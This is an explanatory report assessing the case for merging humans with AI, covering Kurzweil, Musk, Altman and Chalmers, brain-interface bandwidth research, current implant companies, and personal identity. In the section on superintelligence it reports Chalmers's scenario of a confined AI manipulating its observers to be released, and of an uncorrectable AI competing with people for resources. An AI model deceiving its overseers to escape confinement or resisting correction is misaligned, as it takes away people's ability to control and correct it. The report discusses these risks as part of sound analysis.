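# Would merging with AI secure a good future for humans?

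## The proposal to merge with AI and the argument behind it

The proposal to merge with AI is that humans join their minds to machine intelligence so closely that the two act as one agent. Its best-known supporters are the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the entrepreneur Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. They differ widely on method. Kurzweil expects microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels, Musk founded a company to make electrode implants, and Altman has written that a close enough friendship with a chatbot might count as a merge. All three expect machines to become far more intelligent than people, and they think joining with the machines gives people their best chance of keeping a place in that world.

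### Superintelligence and the fear of losing control

The forecast concerns superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) defines it as a system at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The usual reason for expecting superintelligence goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who observed in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual task. A machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, so it could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. Many writers now call it the singularity, though Kurzweil uses that word for the point when people expand their minds by merging with AI.

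Chalmers reconstructs Good's reasoning as follows. AI will become as intelligent as people, then more intelligent than any person, then superintelligent, unless something stops those who could take the next step, for example a disaster or a deliberate decision. Chalmers lists cures for all known diseases and an end to poverty among the possible benefits, and an end to the human race among the dangers.

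Much of the worry is about control. An AI system is aligned when its aims and conduct fit what the people it serves intend and value, and a very capable system may not be aligned. Chalmers notes that some possible designs keep a system's goals independent of its reasoning, so better reasoning would only help it pursue the goals it already had (he doubts that every AI must work this way). Such a system may compete with people for space and energy if it shares the physical world with them, and it may be impossible to correct afterwards. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) reports the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, that nobody can recall a self-improving AI once it exists, so its designers have to "get it right the first time".

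Chalmers concludes that a superintelligence cannot be perfectly confined, even in a simulated world designed so that nothing leaks out. The system is of no use unless its makers at least observe it, and observing it already lets information out. A superintelligence that understood human psychology could act, while observed, in whatever way would lead its makers to release it, and this would be easier if they also talked with it. Chalmers still recommends simulated worlds for the early stages, while the systems are weaker.

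Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that the fundamental problem is the raw power superintelligence would confer, together with lower barriers to making dangerous technologies. On this view, even an obedient system could be catastrophic in the wrong hands. The same concern applies to merged humans, who would hold that sort of power themselves.

Alignment and confinement both treat the AI as separate from people, who must shape its aims or limit its reach. Supporters of merging want to remove that separation. If a human grows into the superintelligent being, there is no separate AI to align or confine. How appealing this remains depends on what "merging" means, and people use the word for very different things.

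### What joins to what

The essay *Humanity's Next Leap* describes the merge as a spectrum rather than a single event or a yes-or-no choice. The phone is at the loose end. According to Axios' *Elon Musk*, Musk told "Axios on HBO" in 2018 that phones, computers and watches already form a "digital tertiary layer" on people's thinking. Kurzweil similarly said in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Ray Kurzweil* episode that he is much smarter with a phone than without one, though he keeps misplacing it.

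Here, the eyes, ears and fingers connect a person's attention to a device. The phone is a tool, but its software is less clearly one, because recommendation algorithms pursue targets that their makers set, which may not be the user's. A chatbot is closer still to being another party. Even if a person and a chatbot become close friends, they are still two separate parties, so this is merging only in a very loose sense.

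A brain-computer interface is a device that links the brain to a computer and records brain activity (called reading), changes it by stimulation (called writing), or both. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) lists the medical uses: treatment for Parkinson's disease and paralysis, and artificial limbs that people can move, and even feel, with their minds. Musk's version is a chip with very fine wires that surgeons would implant in the skull. The interface itself is only a channel between neurons and a computer, much as a telephone line is a channel between two callers. Whether the person has gained a tool or a companion depends on what the interface connects them to. A robotic arm has no aims, but an AI system that plans and acts may well have some, and wiring it to the brain would not make it part of the person.

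Kurzweil's proposal, the cloud extension, is meant to close that gap. The neocortex is the brain's outer layer, where by his account people do their thinking, and he pictures it as a pyramid of levels with a small one at the top. As Kurzweil explains in *What Merging with AI Could Mean for Humanity*, robots the size of red blood cells would enter the brain through the capillaries and wirelessly connect its top layer to digital neurons on remote computers. By the time this happens, Kurzweil predicts in *The Singularity is Nearer*, his 2024 sequel, the nonbiological part of the mind will have thousands of times the capacity of the biological part. In a talk reproduced in the web collection *Ray Kurzweil*, he says that people will not know whether an answer came from the biological brain or from the extension, so using the added neurons would not be like consulting a phone.

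Kurzweil describes the added part in two ways, which suggest different answers to whether it is an agent. In the 2024 book he writes of layers of virtual neurons, which sounds like spare cortex with no aims of its own that the person could fill with their own thoughts. In the Fridman interview he talks about large language models, with their hundred billion or more parameters, and suggests that connecting "this" to the neocortex would add to people's ability to make distinctions. A language model is trained before it is connected to the person's brain, and it keeps whatever dispositions the training produced. Kurzweil does not distinguish between receiving empty neurons and receiving a trained model, though the two would put a person in quite different positions.

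Gradual replacement means exchanging parts of a brain for artificial parts one at a time until little or nothing biological is left. Chalmers describes the most discussed version. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and then takes its place, perhaps sending the computation to an outside computer by radio. It then moves on to the next neuron, and continues until none of the original neurons remain. Each new part connects to the old neuron's neighbours and does its job, with no further aims. This doesn't make the person more intelligent, so any gain in intelligence would have to come from a further step, during or after the replacement.

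Uploading means scanning a brain and running a working copy of it, called a whole brain emulation, on a computer. Chalmers thinks a destructive method may be the first to become feasible. Technicians would freeze the brain, slice it layer by layer, record the neurons and their connections in each layer, and load the record into a model that also simulates how neurons behave over time. A nondestructive method would need imaging fine enough to capture individual synapses at work, and in 2010 he saw no such technology on the horizon. Uploading creates a separate program with the same organisation as the brain, rather than joining the brain to a machine. If the program works at all, it is an agent in its own right, and its aims should be those of the person whose brain it copies. Engineers could afterwards speed the copy up, enlarge it or connect it to other software.

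So the two closest forms of merging need not involve any AI in the ordinary sense. Their artificial part is a replica of human machinery, and the worry about a foreign agent returns only when somebody enhances the replica. In the looser forms, a foreign agent is present from the start, connected to the person through a channel. Supporters of merging tend to switch between these forms without saying so, citing phones as evidence that merging has begun and something like the cloud extension as the reason it will end well.

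### Why its supporters want it

Kurzweil's main argument in the 2005 book is that biological intelligence has a roughly fixed capacity while information technology improves exponentially, so people who want to think better will have to use nonbiological parts. He expects those parts eventually to "predominate". He does not regard this as the end of humanity, and he rejects the word "posthuman" by asking where the line would fall, and whether someone with 500 million tiny robots in the brain is still human but someone with 650 million is not. He defines being human as belonging to a civilisation that seeks to extend its boundaries, and he sees merging as one more extension.

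The safety argument takes up a single paragraph of that book, under the heading "Protection from 'Unfriendly' Strong AI". Strong AI is his term for AI that matches or surpasses human intelligence. He admits that the safeguards he has just described against runaway nanotechnology would not hold against an intelligent opponent, which could find a way round them. He also says there will be no absolute protection against strong AI. His answer is an open free market, in which technology advances in small steps and buyers have to accept each one. He thinks this is the best environment for technology to take on widespread human values. He adds that strong AI is emerging from many separate efforts and will be deeply embedded in civilisation's infrastructure and in people's bodies and brains. "As such," he writes, "it will reflect our values because it will be us." The whole proposal depends on this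 claim.

That paragraph contains two arguments. The first is about markets, and it would apply equally to AI that isn't implanted, since people can refuse to buy a chatbot as easily as an implant. The second is about identity, and holds that an AI that is part of a person has that person's values because it is that person. Only the identity argument gives a reason to merge. Bill Hibbard (2005), in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil*, answered it within months with the question "But which of us?", and expected the wealthy and powerful to come first. He pointed out that "we" also build and control nuclear weapons. Kurzweil's "us" can mean the person with the implant or humanity as a whole, and the claim that each implanted AI is part of somebody is not enough to show that humanity would be safe.

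In the 2024 book, Kurzweil puts the same idea more mildly. He writes that AI will become an extension of people rather than their competitor, and in his summary of the book he says that it "is not an alien invasion". But he also warns in the introduction that humanity's very survival is in question if it fails to meet the scientific, ethical, social and political challenges on the way.

In the 2018 interview, Musk called AI an existential threat. He said that when humans became much smarter than gorillas and chimpanzees, they pushed them into small corners of the Earth, and that something similar could happen to humans. He doubted that governments would react in time, because regulation moves slowly and steadily while the threat grows exponentially. The long-term aspiration of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, was therefore "to achieve a symbiosis with artificial intelligence". Medical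 products come first on this plan. Fortune (2017) reported that Neuralink was aiming for a product to help with severe brain injuries, while Musk was already talking of implants that would let people exchange concepts directly, which he called "consensual telepathy".

He also gave a political reason, which the other two do not stress. He said symbiosis would make intelligence more democratic by preventing governments and large corporations from monopolizing it in purely digital form. This worry differs from the one about gorillas because a monopoly could be ruinous even if every AI obeyed its owner perfectly. Spreading implants widely could also fail to help if the AI they connected to obeyed nobody. Musk presents symbiosis as the answer to both problems.

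Altman's version is a blog post from 2017. Altman, in *The Merge*, takes it as settled that superhuman AI will arrive unless humanity destroys itself first, and that genetic enhancement and brain-machine interfaces will arrive as well. The argument for merging then takes two sentences. If two species both want something that only one can have, and the thing in question is dominance of the planet and beyond, they will have conflict. It would be better for everyone to be on one team whose members care about each other's well-being. Hence a merge is "probably our best-case scenario". The alternative he describes is that humans serve as the "biological bootloader" for digital intelligence and then fade away. (A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and hands over to the main system.)

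Altman thinks the merge has already started. He writes that phones tell people what to do and when, feeds determine how they feel, and search engines decide what they think, and he describes his own struggle with what he calls addiction to the internet. This is a believable enough account of humans and machines acting together, but it is odd evidence in a text that recommends the merge, because it gives the machines much of the control.

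### Four options for humans

Chalmers states the motive most carefully and, unlike these three men, sets out the alternatives in full. He sees four options for humans in a world with AI systems far more intelligent than people: extinction, isolation, inferiority and integration.

Extinction is undesirable from a self-interested point of view. In isolation, people survive but have little or no contact with the AI systems, perhaps because one side lives in a virtual world. Chalmers compares this to cultural and technological isolationism, in which people blind themselves to progress elsewhere, and expects many to find it unattractive. Inferiority means sharing a world with the systems, but not as their equals. He doubts this would work, because the machines would almost certainly run enormously faster than people, and he thinks it would threaten to make human lives much less significant. He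 concedes that inferiority looks better if the systems value human happiness above all else, but even then he would much prefer humans to be their peers.

That leaves integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves, either by enhancing their brains or by emulating them and enhancing the emulation. He acknowledges that people will probably have to give up their biological core entirely to match the speed and capacity of nonbiological systems in the long run.

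This is an argument by elimination about what to want. Somebody who finds a comfortable inferiority acceptable, like that of a well-loved pet, can accept the third option. The argument also does not establish that integration is available. Chalmers mentions two ways it could come about. Superhuman intelligence might first arise through enhancing humans, or people might create superhuman AI by other means and integrate with it later, perhaps because they designed it to value human enhancement. If the AI comes first, people have to solve the alignment problem before anybody integrates. Merging would then be a result of the AI being good, so it could not be what makes the AI good.

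### The argument in six premises

These writers draw conclusions of different strengths. Altman claims only that a merge is probably the best case, which could still be poor. Chalmers claims that integration is preferable to the other three options. Kurzweil goes further in his sentence about values, claiming that AI which is part of people will be on their side, and Musk presents symbiosis as a defence against an existential threat. This report examines the strong claim that merging would secure a good future for humans, which requires something like the following six premises.

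1. Connection. A machine's abilities can become a person's own. If they cannot, the person has a faster line to an AI that remains somebody or something else.
2. Survival. The being that results is still the person who began the process. Otherwise a good outcome for that being is an outcome for a successor, and the person may have died to produce it.
3. Values. The merged being keeps values that people today would endorse. Survival does not guarantee this, since people can live through changes of character that their earlier selves would have dreaded.
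4. Control. The human part directs the whole. A person who only watches, or only believes that the decisions are his or her own, gives the combined system a human face and little else.
5. Competition. AI systems without a human part do not displace merged humans. Joining one machine does nothing by itself about all the others.
6. Timing. Merging comes early enough to matter, before unmerged AI has settled the question, and reaches enough people that the result is good for humanity and more than a privileged few.

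Together, these six premises are meant to show that merging secures a good outcome. "Secures" is a demanding standard, because all six must be true. Someone who gave each premise a 90 percent chance and treated them as independent would give the whole set about a 53 percent chance (0.9 to the sixth power). This calculation only illustrates how much confidence each premise needs, since the premises are surely not independent. For instance, technology good enough to make a machine's abilities one's own might also make it easier to keep the human part in charge, but waiting until the technology is that good makes the timing worse.

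Someone who wants less from merging can drop a premise of the argument. A reader who cares more about humanity's future than about any individual could drop the premise about survival, as long as the successors had good values. Altman may hold this view, since he writes of people designing their own "descendants". Others might accept a merged being in which the machine part decides, provided it decides well. The argument would then depend more on values and less on control. These proposals are weaker, and they give up some of what made merging attractive, namely that the people who now fear AI would themselves survive.

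The table shows how far each supporter argues for the premises in the works discussed above.

| Premise | Kurzweil | Musk | Altman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Argues for it, from trends in computing and brain science | Asserts it, with a sketch of the device | Treats it as inevitable and partly here |
| Survival | Argues for it, from a theory of the self | Takes it for granted | Takes it for granted, or does without it |
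| Values | Infers it from survival, with help from the market | Takes it for granted | States it as a hope |
| Control | Takes it for granted, or rejects the question | Takes it for granted | Takes it for granted, against his own examples |
| Competition | Infers it from merging | Argues that unmerged humans lose, assumes that merged ones do not | Argues that unmerged humans face conflict, assumes that merged ones do not |
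| Timing | Argues for it, from exponential trends | Gives a rough estimate for the device and urges haste | Expects it soon and calls for worldwide coordination |

Kurzweil makes the fullest case, though he might dispute the entry on control. He could reply that it makes no sense to ask which part directs the whole once the nonbiological part is as much the person as the neurons are. In the 2005 book he asks whether people will still link their consciousness to the biological part when the rest is billions of times more capable, and he plainly expects them not to. But then his claims about values and control also depend on the premise that the person survives the merger. If the enlarged being is not the person, the market is the only other thing in his argument that would give it human values.

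Publishers Weekly's review of the 2024 book *The Singularity Is Nearer* quotes Kurzweil as expecting people to build the brain interfaces "aided by superhuman AI". In his forecast, then, superhuman AI exists before the merger that is supposed to make it part of humanity, so he needs some other reason to think that it will be helpful until then.

Musk and Altman mostly use the examples of the gorillas and the two species to argue that people who stay as they are will be in trouble. This is half of the premise about competition, and arguably the easier half. It gives people a reason to look for a way out. Neither of them defends the separate claim that a person with an implant would fare better against a purely digital superintelligence.

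Chalmers's emphasis is almost the reverse. He gives special attention to whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person, and counts both among the hardest questions in philosophy. He thinks consciousness depends on how a system is organised, not on whether it is biological, so an upload that reproduced the brain's organisation could be conscious. His discussion of the four options does not cover whether enhancement would leave people's values in place or who would be in charge of an integrated mind.

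## Whether a brain interface can make a machine's abilities ours

The connection premise requires a machine's abilities to become a person's own. The person would have to think with them, roughly as people think with their own memory or eyesight. Access alone is not enough, since someone who gets a proof from a chatbot is no better at mathematics than before. Musk expects an implant to let people think with a machine's abilities because of its speed.

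### The bandwidth argument

Musk thinks people have too little bandwidth, which is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) quotes remarks from 2018 in which he called communication through the fingers "just too slow". He planned to achieve symbiosis with AI through a high-bandwidth interface.

The fullest version of the argument is a very long 2017 post about Neuralink by Tim Urban, who writes the blog Wait But Why. The blogger niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a collection of arguments for and against posted on the forum LessWrong, calls Urban's post the most thorough case that brain interfaces would help with alignment. niplav still finds it unclear how the merging is supposed to work. Spelled out, the reasoning seems to be this:

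1. Thought is fast and rich.
2. Fingers and speech let only a little of it out at a time.
3. So when a person works with a computer, the channel between them sets the pace.
4. An interface that deals directly with neurons could carry far more.
5. With a wide enough channel, the person's will and the AI's abilities would work as one.

We can measure whether thought is that fast, but it is harder to check whether a high-bandwidth connection between a person and an AI would make them a single mind. The best argument that it would is that a brain's distinct regions, connected by fibres, form one mind. But those regions developed together and share a body and a history, unlike a person and an AI.

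### Ten bits per second

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Twenty such answers pick out one possibility among about a million. Zheng and Meister, two biologists at the California Institute of Technology, use the game Twenty Questions as an illustration. If a good guesser usually wins, the other player must have chosen among about a million things in the few seconds allowed. That is 20 bits over a few seconds, or 10 bits per second at most. Meister told The Transmitter that one way to think of the rate is as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

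When some possibilities are likelier than others, an answer carries less information. The general measure is entropy. If a person might perform any of a set of actions A in the next second, and action a has probability p(a), then

H(A) = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a).

Applied to raw movement, this formula gives almost any number one likes, because finer measurement of a twitching finger always finds more distinct actions. Zheng and Meister avoid the problem by giving the person a task. A typist who strikes the right key in 92 milliseconds and not 91 has done nothing different as far as the text is concerned. They then subtract the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the whole context C, meaning the task and everything the person has done so far:

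I = H(A) − H(A|C).

The subtracted term is zero when a person performs flawlessly, because the context then determines what they will do. Mistakes increase the term and so lower the rate.

Their first example is typing. An advanced typist copying a manuscript types 120 words a minute, which at 5 characters a word is 10 keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that its entropy is only about 1 bit per character, rather than the five or six bits that the dozens of keys on a keyboard might suggest. The typist's rate is therefore about 10 bits per second. Typists depend on the predictability of English, and their speed drops sharply when they have to type random characters.

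The same kind of calculation for other activities gives these rates, from the survey by Zheng and Meister:

| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits, world record | 4.9 |
| Pressing the key that matches a light | about 5 |
| Playing Tetris at the top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Moving the arm quickly between targets | 10 to 12 |
| Studying a Rubik's Cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
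| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards, world record | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28 to 45 |
| Recognising objects | 30 to 50 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

"Ten" therefore indicates only an order of magnitude. Some of the higher estimates are generous. The one for speech, for instance, includes much of the redundancy that the typing estimate removes. A separate study, *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated only 3 to 4 bits per second for cognitive control, the high-level process through which people direct their thinking. A factor of four either way hardly matters to Zheng and Meister, because they want to explain a factor of roughly 100 million between the 10 bits per second a typist uses and the about 1.6 billion that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit.

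If people type at 10 bits per second and could communicate at 40 by some better route, an interface might let them communicate four times as fast. That would be a welcome improvement, but much smaller than what Musk has in mind.

Zheng and Meister give several reasons for placing the limit in the brain. If the fingers were the bottleneck, tasks that don't use them should be much faster, but they aren't. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a scrambled Rubik's Cube and then solve it without looking. In one record solve of 12.78 seconds, the competitor studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2^65 possible arrangements, so the competitor took in 65 bits at just under 12 bits per second. Such competitors tend to spend about as long looking as moving, which would be odd if the muscles were far slower than the mind. Speech evolved for communication, yet a comfortable narration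 pace of 160 words a minute is only 13 bits per second.

Slow neurons cannot explain this either, because a single neuron in the cortex, firing a few times a second, transmits roughly 10 bits per second, as much as the whole person. The slow stage seems to be the one where a person settles on one thing to think or do. People who face two competing tasks must wait to start the second. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, and guests at a noisy party can follow only one conversation. Zheng and Meister distinguish an "outer brain", which handles the senses and muscles in parallel at very high rates, from an "inner brain", which works on the few bits that matter for behaviour at that moment. They do not claim to know why the inner brain is so slow, and they find no convincing account of which neural resource limits it.

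"The Unbearable Slowness of Being" uses the term "Musk illusion" for the belief that our inner life is much faster than our outward behavior. A person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once, though they have to happen one after another. The paper predicts that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer through his electrodes at about 10 bits per second, and suggests that he could use a telephone instead.

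### Replies to the estimate

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate leaves out the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip. Including them, he said, would give "a vastly higher bit rate". According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), Sauerbrei and a colleague, Pruszynski, make the same objection in a published comment, arguing that unconscious control of movement engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system.

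Sauerbrei nevertheless called the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". For merging, that concession matters more than the objection, because Musk wants people to convey what they think and intend, which is the slow, conscious part. The objection still leaves open the possibility that someone could learn to move an artificial limb as fluently as other people walk. A machine's strength might become a person's own in that way, but it is harder to see how its intelligence would.

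Matt Angle of Paradromics, which makes brain implants and so has a commercial interest in the answer, also accepts in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces* that behaviour is slow. He calculates that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second, if 14 major groups of joints are each allowed only 10 positions and recorded 10 times a second. That is roughly ten times what the mind appears to process. On these numbers the mind limits behaviour more than the body does, and Angle remarks that the best candidate for replacement may be people's thinking.

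He defends high-capacity implants because slow decisions can still be hard to read from the brain. A device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find the 10 bits that matter, just as a traffic camera has to take a sharp picture of a car to recover the few characters on its number plate. He thinks people care about experience as well as decisions. He imagines a fairground game in which the player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat and the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each picture calls for one bit of decision. A paralysed player could send that bit through a very simple interface, but would miss most of what makes the game fun.

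Angle is right on both points, but neither supports the bandwidth argument. A sharper camera does not add characters to a number plate. A richer experience is a good reason to give a paralysed person a better artificial arm, but it has little to do with whether anyone could think with an AI.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, Jiang (2026) expects additional interface capacity to bring substantial gains at first and smaller ones later, as the person's own pace becomes the limit. Companies can increase the number of signals a device records, but software then has to tell different brain states apart in those signals, and the person has to select and confirm what he or she means. A word may be active in the brain's language system because the person is about to say it, is reading silently, or is holding it back. Better software can reduce the need for confirmation by predicting what the user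 wants.

Jiang suspects that this pace is deeply built in. The volume of mammalian brains grew several thousandfold over evolution, yet the main brain rhythms stayed at similar frequencies. Following the neuroscientist György Buzsáki, Jiang speculatively explains this by noting that muscles work in much the same way in all mammals, so brains of every size have had to match their speed. Jiang also concedes that all the existing measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they cannot rule out a faster inner stream of plans or meanings that never reaches behaviour. Finding one would revive Musk's argument. The memory contests are some evidence against such a stream, since competitors hardly need to move while they study the cards, but they still have to end up with something they can report.

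Kurzweil's cloud extension avoids part of this criticism, because people wouldn't have to turn their thoughts into messages to reach the added neurons. But Zheng and Meister give some reason to doubt that extra neurons would help. The human prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, already has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies, and a simulated circuit of only 2,000 neurons can reproduce many findings about simple decisions. Yet people still do one thing at a time. The brain isn't short of storage either. Zheng and Meister estimate that its synapses could hold up to 50 terabytes, and that someone learning nonstop for a hundred years at the pace of a card-memory champion would take in less than 4 gigabytes.

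If a brain already has far more neurons and storage than its slow central stage can use, adding more might not speed that stage up. Kurzweil would need the new neurons to do something the old ones do not, such as follow several lines of thought at once. He would also need the person to be aware of them, or at least to have some part in them.

### Bostrom's objections of 2014

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised several of these doubts before Neuralink existed. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* discusses brain interfaces as one of several routes to superintelligence and judges them unlikely to work. *SRG 4*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, gives his reasons. The health risks are substantial, the senses and muscles people already use are hard to improve on, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. Directly downloading thoughts from one brain to another looks infeasible, because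 each brain represents concepts in its own way, with no standard format. As niplav notes, the chapter is about whether interfaces could produce superintelligence, not whether the result would be aligned. It is still relevant to whether an interface could make a machine's abilities ours, because people who gained a superintelligent machine's abilities would themselves be superintelligent.

The health risk remains for any device that surgeons have to put through the skull. That risk is easier to justify for a paralysed patient, who may regain the use of a computer, than for a healthy person, who would gain a quicker way of doing what a phone already does. Patients also depend on the company that makes the implant. Zheng and Meister report that the major makers of electrode implants for the retina went out of business and left people with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

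Bostrom's point about the existing channels still holds. Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate that the human retina sends the brain about 10 million bits per second, and Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at up to 100 million. A large area of cortex then turns the signal into objects, faces and words. An implant that wrote directly to the brain would have to improve on both the nerve and that processing. If anything, AI has made the existing senses harder to beat, because software can now turn its results into speech or pictures that suit them. Zheng and Meister mention a device, practical by 2018, that describes a scene aloud to a blind user. Their measurements also give a figure for the bottleneck that Bostrom suspected.

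Later research has weakened the objection about private formats more than the others. Software does not need a standard format if it can learn each brain's code from examples. Xie and Alanwar cite research in which models decode continuous language from brain scans. They also cite work in which speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story showed activity in a common conceptual space. However, a study of common nouns such as "penguin" found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings among 100 people. A decoder trained on one person's brain could presumably learn that person's meanings.

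All of this helps with reading much more than with writing. To read a concept, software has to recognise a pattern of brain activity. To write one, a device would have to produce the pattern in the right neurons of a brain that is already busy, and the person would have to be able to use it. Jiang gives the example of copying a pattern of activity from one pianist's brain to another's. The pattern would have to match the second pianist's hands, muscles, senses and ways of correcting mistakes, so Jiang thinks stimulation could speed up practice but not replace it. Jiang sets aside the question of whether an interface could write purely factual knowledge into a brain.

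### What the devices can do

The bandwidth argument is largely correct for people who cannot move or speak, because their bodies are the obstacle. Zheng and Meister describe implants for paralysed patients that record from the brain's motor areas with an array of 100 electrodes. In 2021, one system decoded intended handwriting at 90 characters a minute, which Zheng and Meister convert to 1.5 bits per second. In 2023, another decoded intended speech at up to 62 words a minute, about half the typist's speed. That is roughly 5 bits per second by the same arithmetic as for typing, before any deduction for errors.

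Both figures are old for this field. Jiang writes that recent systems decode attempted speech at high rates, and that some reconstruct part of the meaning of language people hear or imagine. Angle says electrodes inside the cortex already let people communicate at about the speed of average typing and texting. So the best implants seem to be approaching ordinary human rates, where Zheng and Meister would expect the gains to level off.

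Devices outside the skull are much further behind. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* tested an interface that needs no implant and found rates of 0.32 to 0.47 bits per second for pointing at targets on a screen, compared with 4.78 to 6.37 for a mouse. (Pointing studies calculate bits from the difficulty of the targets, so these rates are only loosely comparable with those for typing.) A healthy user who switched from a mouse to such a device would lose more than nine-tenths of their pointing speed.

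Writing information into the brain lags well behind reading it out. One of the longest-running efforts stimulates cells in the retina with signals from a video camera. As of 2024, Zheng and Meister called it "altogether unsuccessful", because every patient remained legally blind after decades of work. Angle, who wants to restore sight with better implants, agrees that a spoken description is probably more useful for now than a device that makes 100 tiny flashes in the visual field. This gap is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to merge with AI. Reading the brain lets a person give an AI instructions, but the AI's abilities have to get into the brain, and a person who receives them as words on a screen is still using a tool.

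Neuralink, the most prominent company in the field, makes a wireless chip that patients with spinal cord injuries use to control computers with their thoughts. Roughly a dozen people have the chip, according to Oreskovic (2026) in *AI visionary Ray Kurzweil is joining a Silicon Valley startup*, though that number may be out of date. Two newer companies hope to avoid surgery. One of them, Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded, has raised $252 million to develop an interface that would use molecules and ultrasound instead of electrodes.

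The other company is Subsense, a four-year-old start-up with $27 million in funding, which Kurzweil joined in September 2026 as an adviser on product and vision. Users would take in electrically charged nanoparticles through the nose, much like an allergy spray. A cap containing magnetic coils would then control the particles to stimulate neurons in chosen areas or read their activity. Oreskovic reports that the company is still preclinical, with some experiments on mice, and that the cap it showed at the announcement was a non-working mock-up. Kurzweil's argument at the event was close to Musk's. He said that smartphones are a barrier that slows people's access to the power of AI, and that the aim is ultimately to merge the phone with the brain.

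If these methods work, they will address much of Bostrom's worry about surgery, though particles in the brain may carry their own risks. Healthy people might also become more willing to try an interface. But a less invasive interface does not speed up the stage at which people decide what they think.

### Faster interaction and new abilities

Even if the engineering succeeds completely, niplav doubts that an implant would let people do anything new with an AI. A person at a keyboard can probably already do everything that a person with an implant could, such as rating the AI's proposals, examining the network's internal workings or analysing how it chooses its actions. The implant would let people do these things faster, and in niplav's view most proposals use "merging" to mean only this faster interaction. The advantage is also a constant factor, so if an implant makes people twice as good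 at supervising an AI, the gain is cancelled once the AI becomes twice as capable.

niplav also concedes that quantity "can have a quality of its own", and this deserves more weight than the post gives it. Writing and computers made people faster thinkers, but they also made new kinds of thinking possible. Number words are an even clearer case. Xie and Alanwar describe the Pirahã, an Amazonian people with no exact words for numbers. The Pirahã can match even a large set of objects one to one without mistakes, but they fail once they have to hold the quantity in memory. Extra time would not solve this, whereas a set of number words does.

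These examples support the idea that tools can change what a mind is able to do, but they are weaker support for implants. Number words and writing came in through the eyes and ears at ordinary speed, and people gained a better code. Xie and Alanwar compare a word to an index in a codebook that speaker and listener share, so that a short message can call up a great deal that the listener already knows. For the same reason, someone who communicates at 10 bits per second can direct a very large machine. A few words may be enough to start a month of work, and a person can speak them into a microphone without needing an implant.

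Reducing delay is a better reason to want an implant than increasing bandwidth. An answer that takes ten minutes to find interrupts a train of thought, while one that comes in a tenth of a second can become part of it, because the thinker still has the whole problem in mind. A good interface might greatly shorten that delay without making anyone decide faster. People might then attempt problems they would otherwise abandon, which looks like a real change in what they can do. Search engines have already brought this kind of change, and it is unclear how much further an implant could take it.

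Brains can also take in new streams of information. Xie and Alanwar mention an experiment in which blind people learned to see using a camera and a device that projected its image onto the skin of their backs. This is probably the most encouraging evidence for the connection premise, because a machine's output became something close to perception, without any implant. The blind subjects acquired a sense, though, and still had to judge for themselves what was in front of them.

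A language model would supply the judgement too. If its conclusions appeared in a person's mind without the steps that led to them, the person would be in much the same position as someone who gets a proof from a chatbot. Understanding the proof means following its steps, which people do one at a time at the slow central stage. In Kurzweil's proposal, the added neurons could carry out the steps instead. Whether the person would then be doing the thinking depends on whether the enlarged mind is still that person.

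## Whether the merged or uploaded being is still the same person

The survival premise holds that the person who begins a merger is the same person afterward. Kurzweil's safety argument depends heavily on this premise, since he expects AI to reflect human values "because it will be us". In *The Future of the Mind*, the philosopher Susan Schneider (2019) imagines someone who adds a microchip for working memory, adds another years later that connects to the internet, and then keeps adding more. She asks, "At what point will you even be you?" In an extract from her book *Artificial You*, Schneider reports that many supporters of radical enhancement don't appreciate that the enhanced being may be someone else.

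People tend to confuse three questions that can have different answers: whether the resulting being would be conscious, whether it would be the same person, and whether humanity would survive if everyone became such a being. A perfect copy of a living woman could be conscious without being her. Humanity might continue, in some sense, through conscious successors even if every individual died in creating them. If the successors were not conscious, it would hardly matter whose memories they had.

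### Whether an upload would be conscious

A being is conscious when there is something it is like to be that being. People feel pain and taste coffee, whereas a thermostat presumably registers the temperature without feeling warm. Neuroscientists can often tell which brain activity goes with which experience, but as Chalmers points out in *Mind Uploading* (2014), nobody has anything close to an accepted theory of why brain activity comes with experience. An upload without experience might still talk and act exactly like the person it replaced, which would make it what philosophers call a zombie.

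Biological theorists of consciousness think only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think the material makes no difference as long as the parts affect one another in the right way, so a computer that reproduced the brain's organisation would be conscious too. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody understands how silicon could be conscious, but says the same is true of neurons, and he knows of no difference in principle between the two that would explain why only neurons could be conscious.

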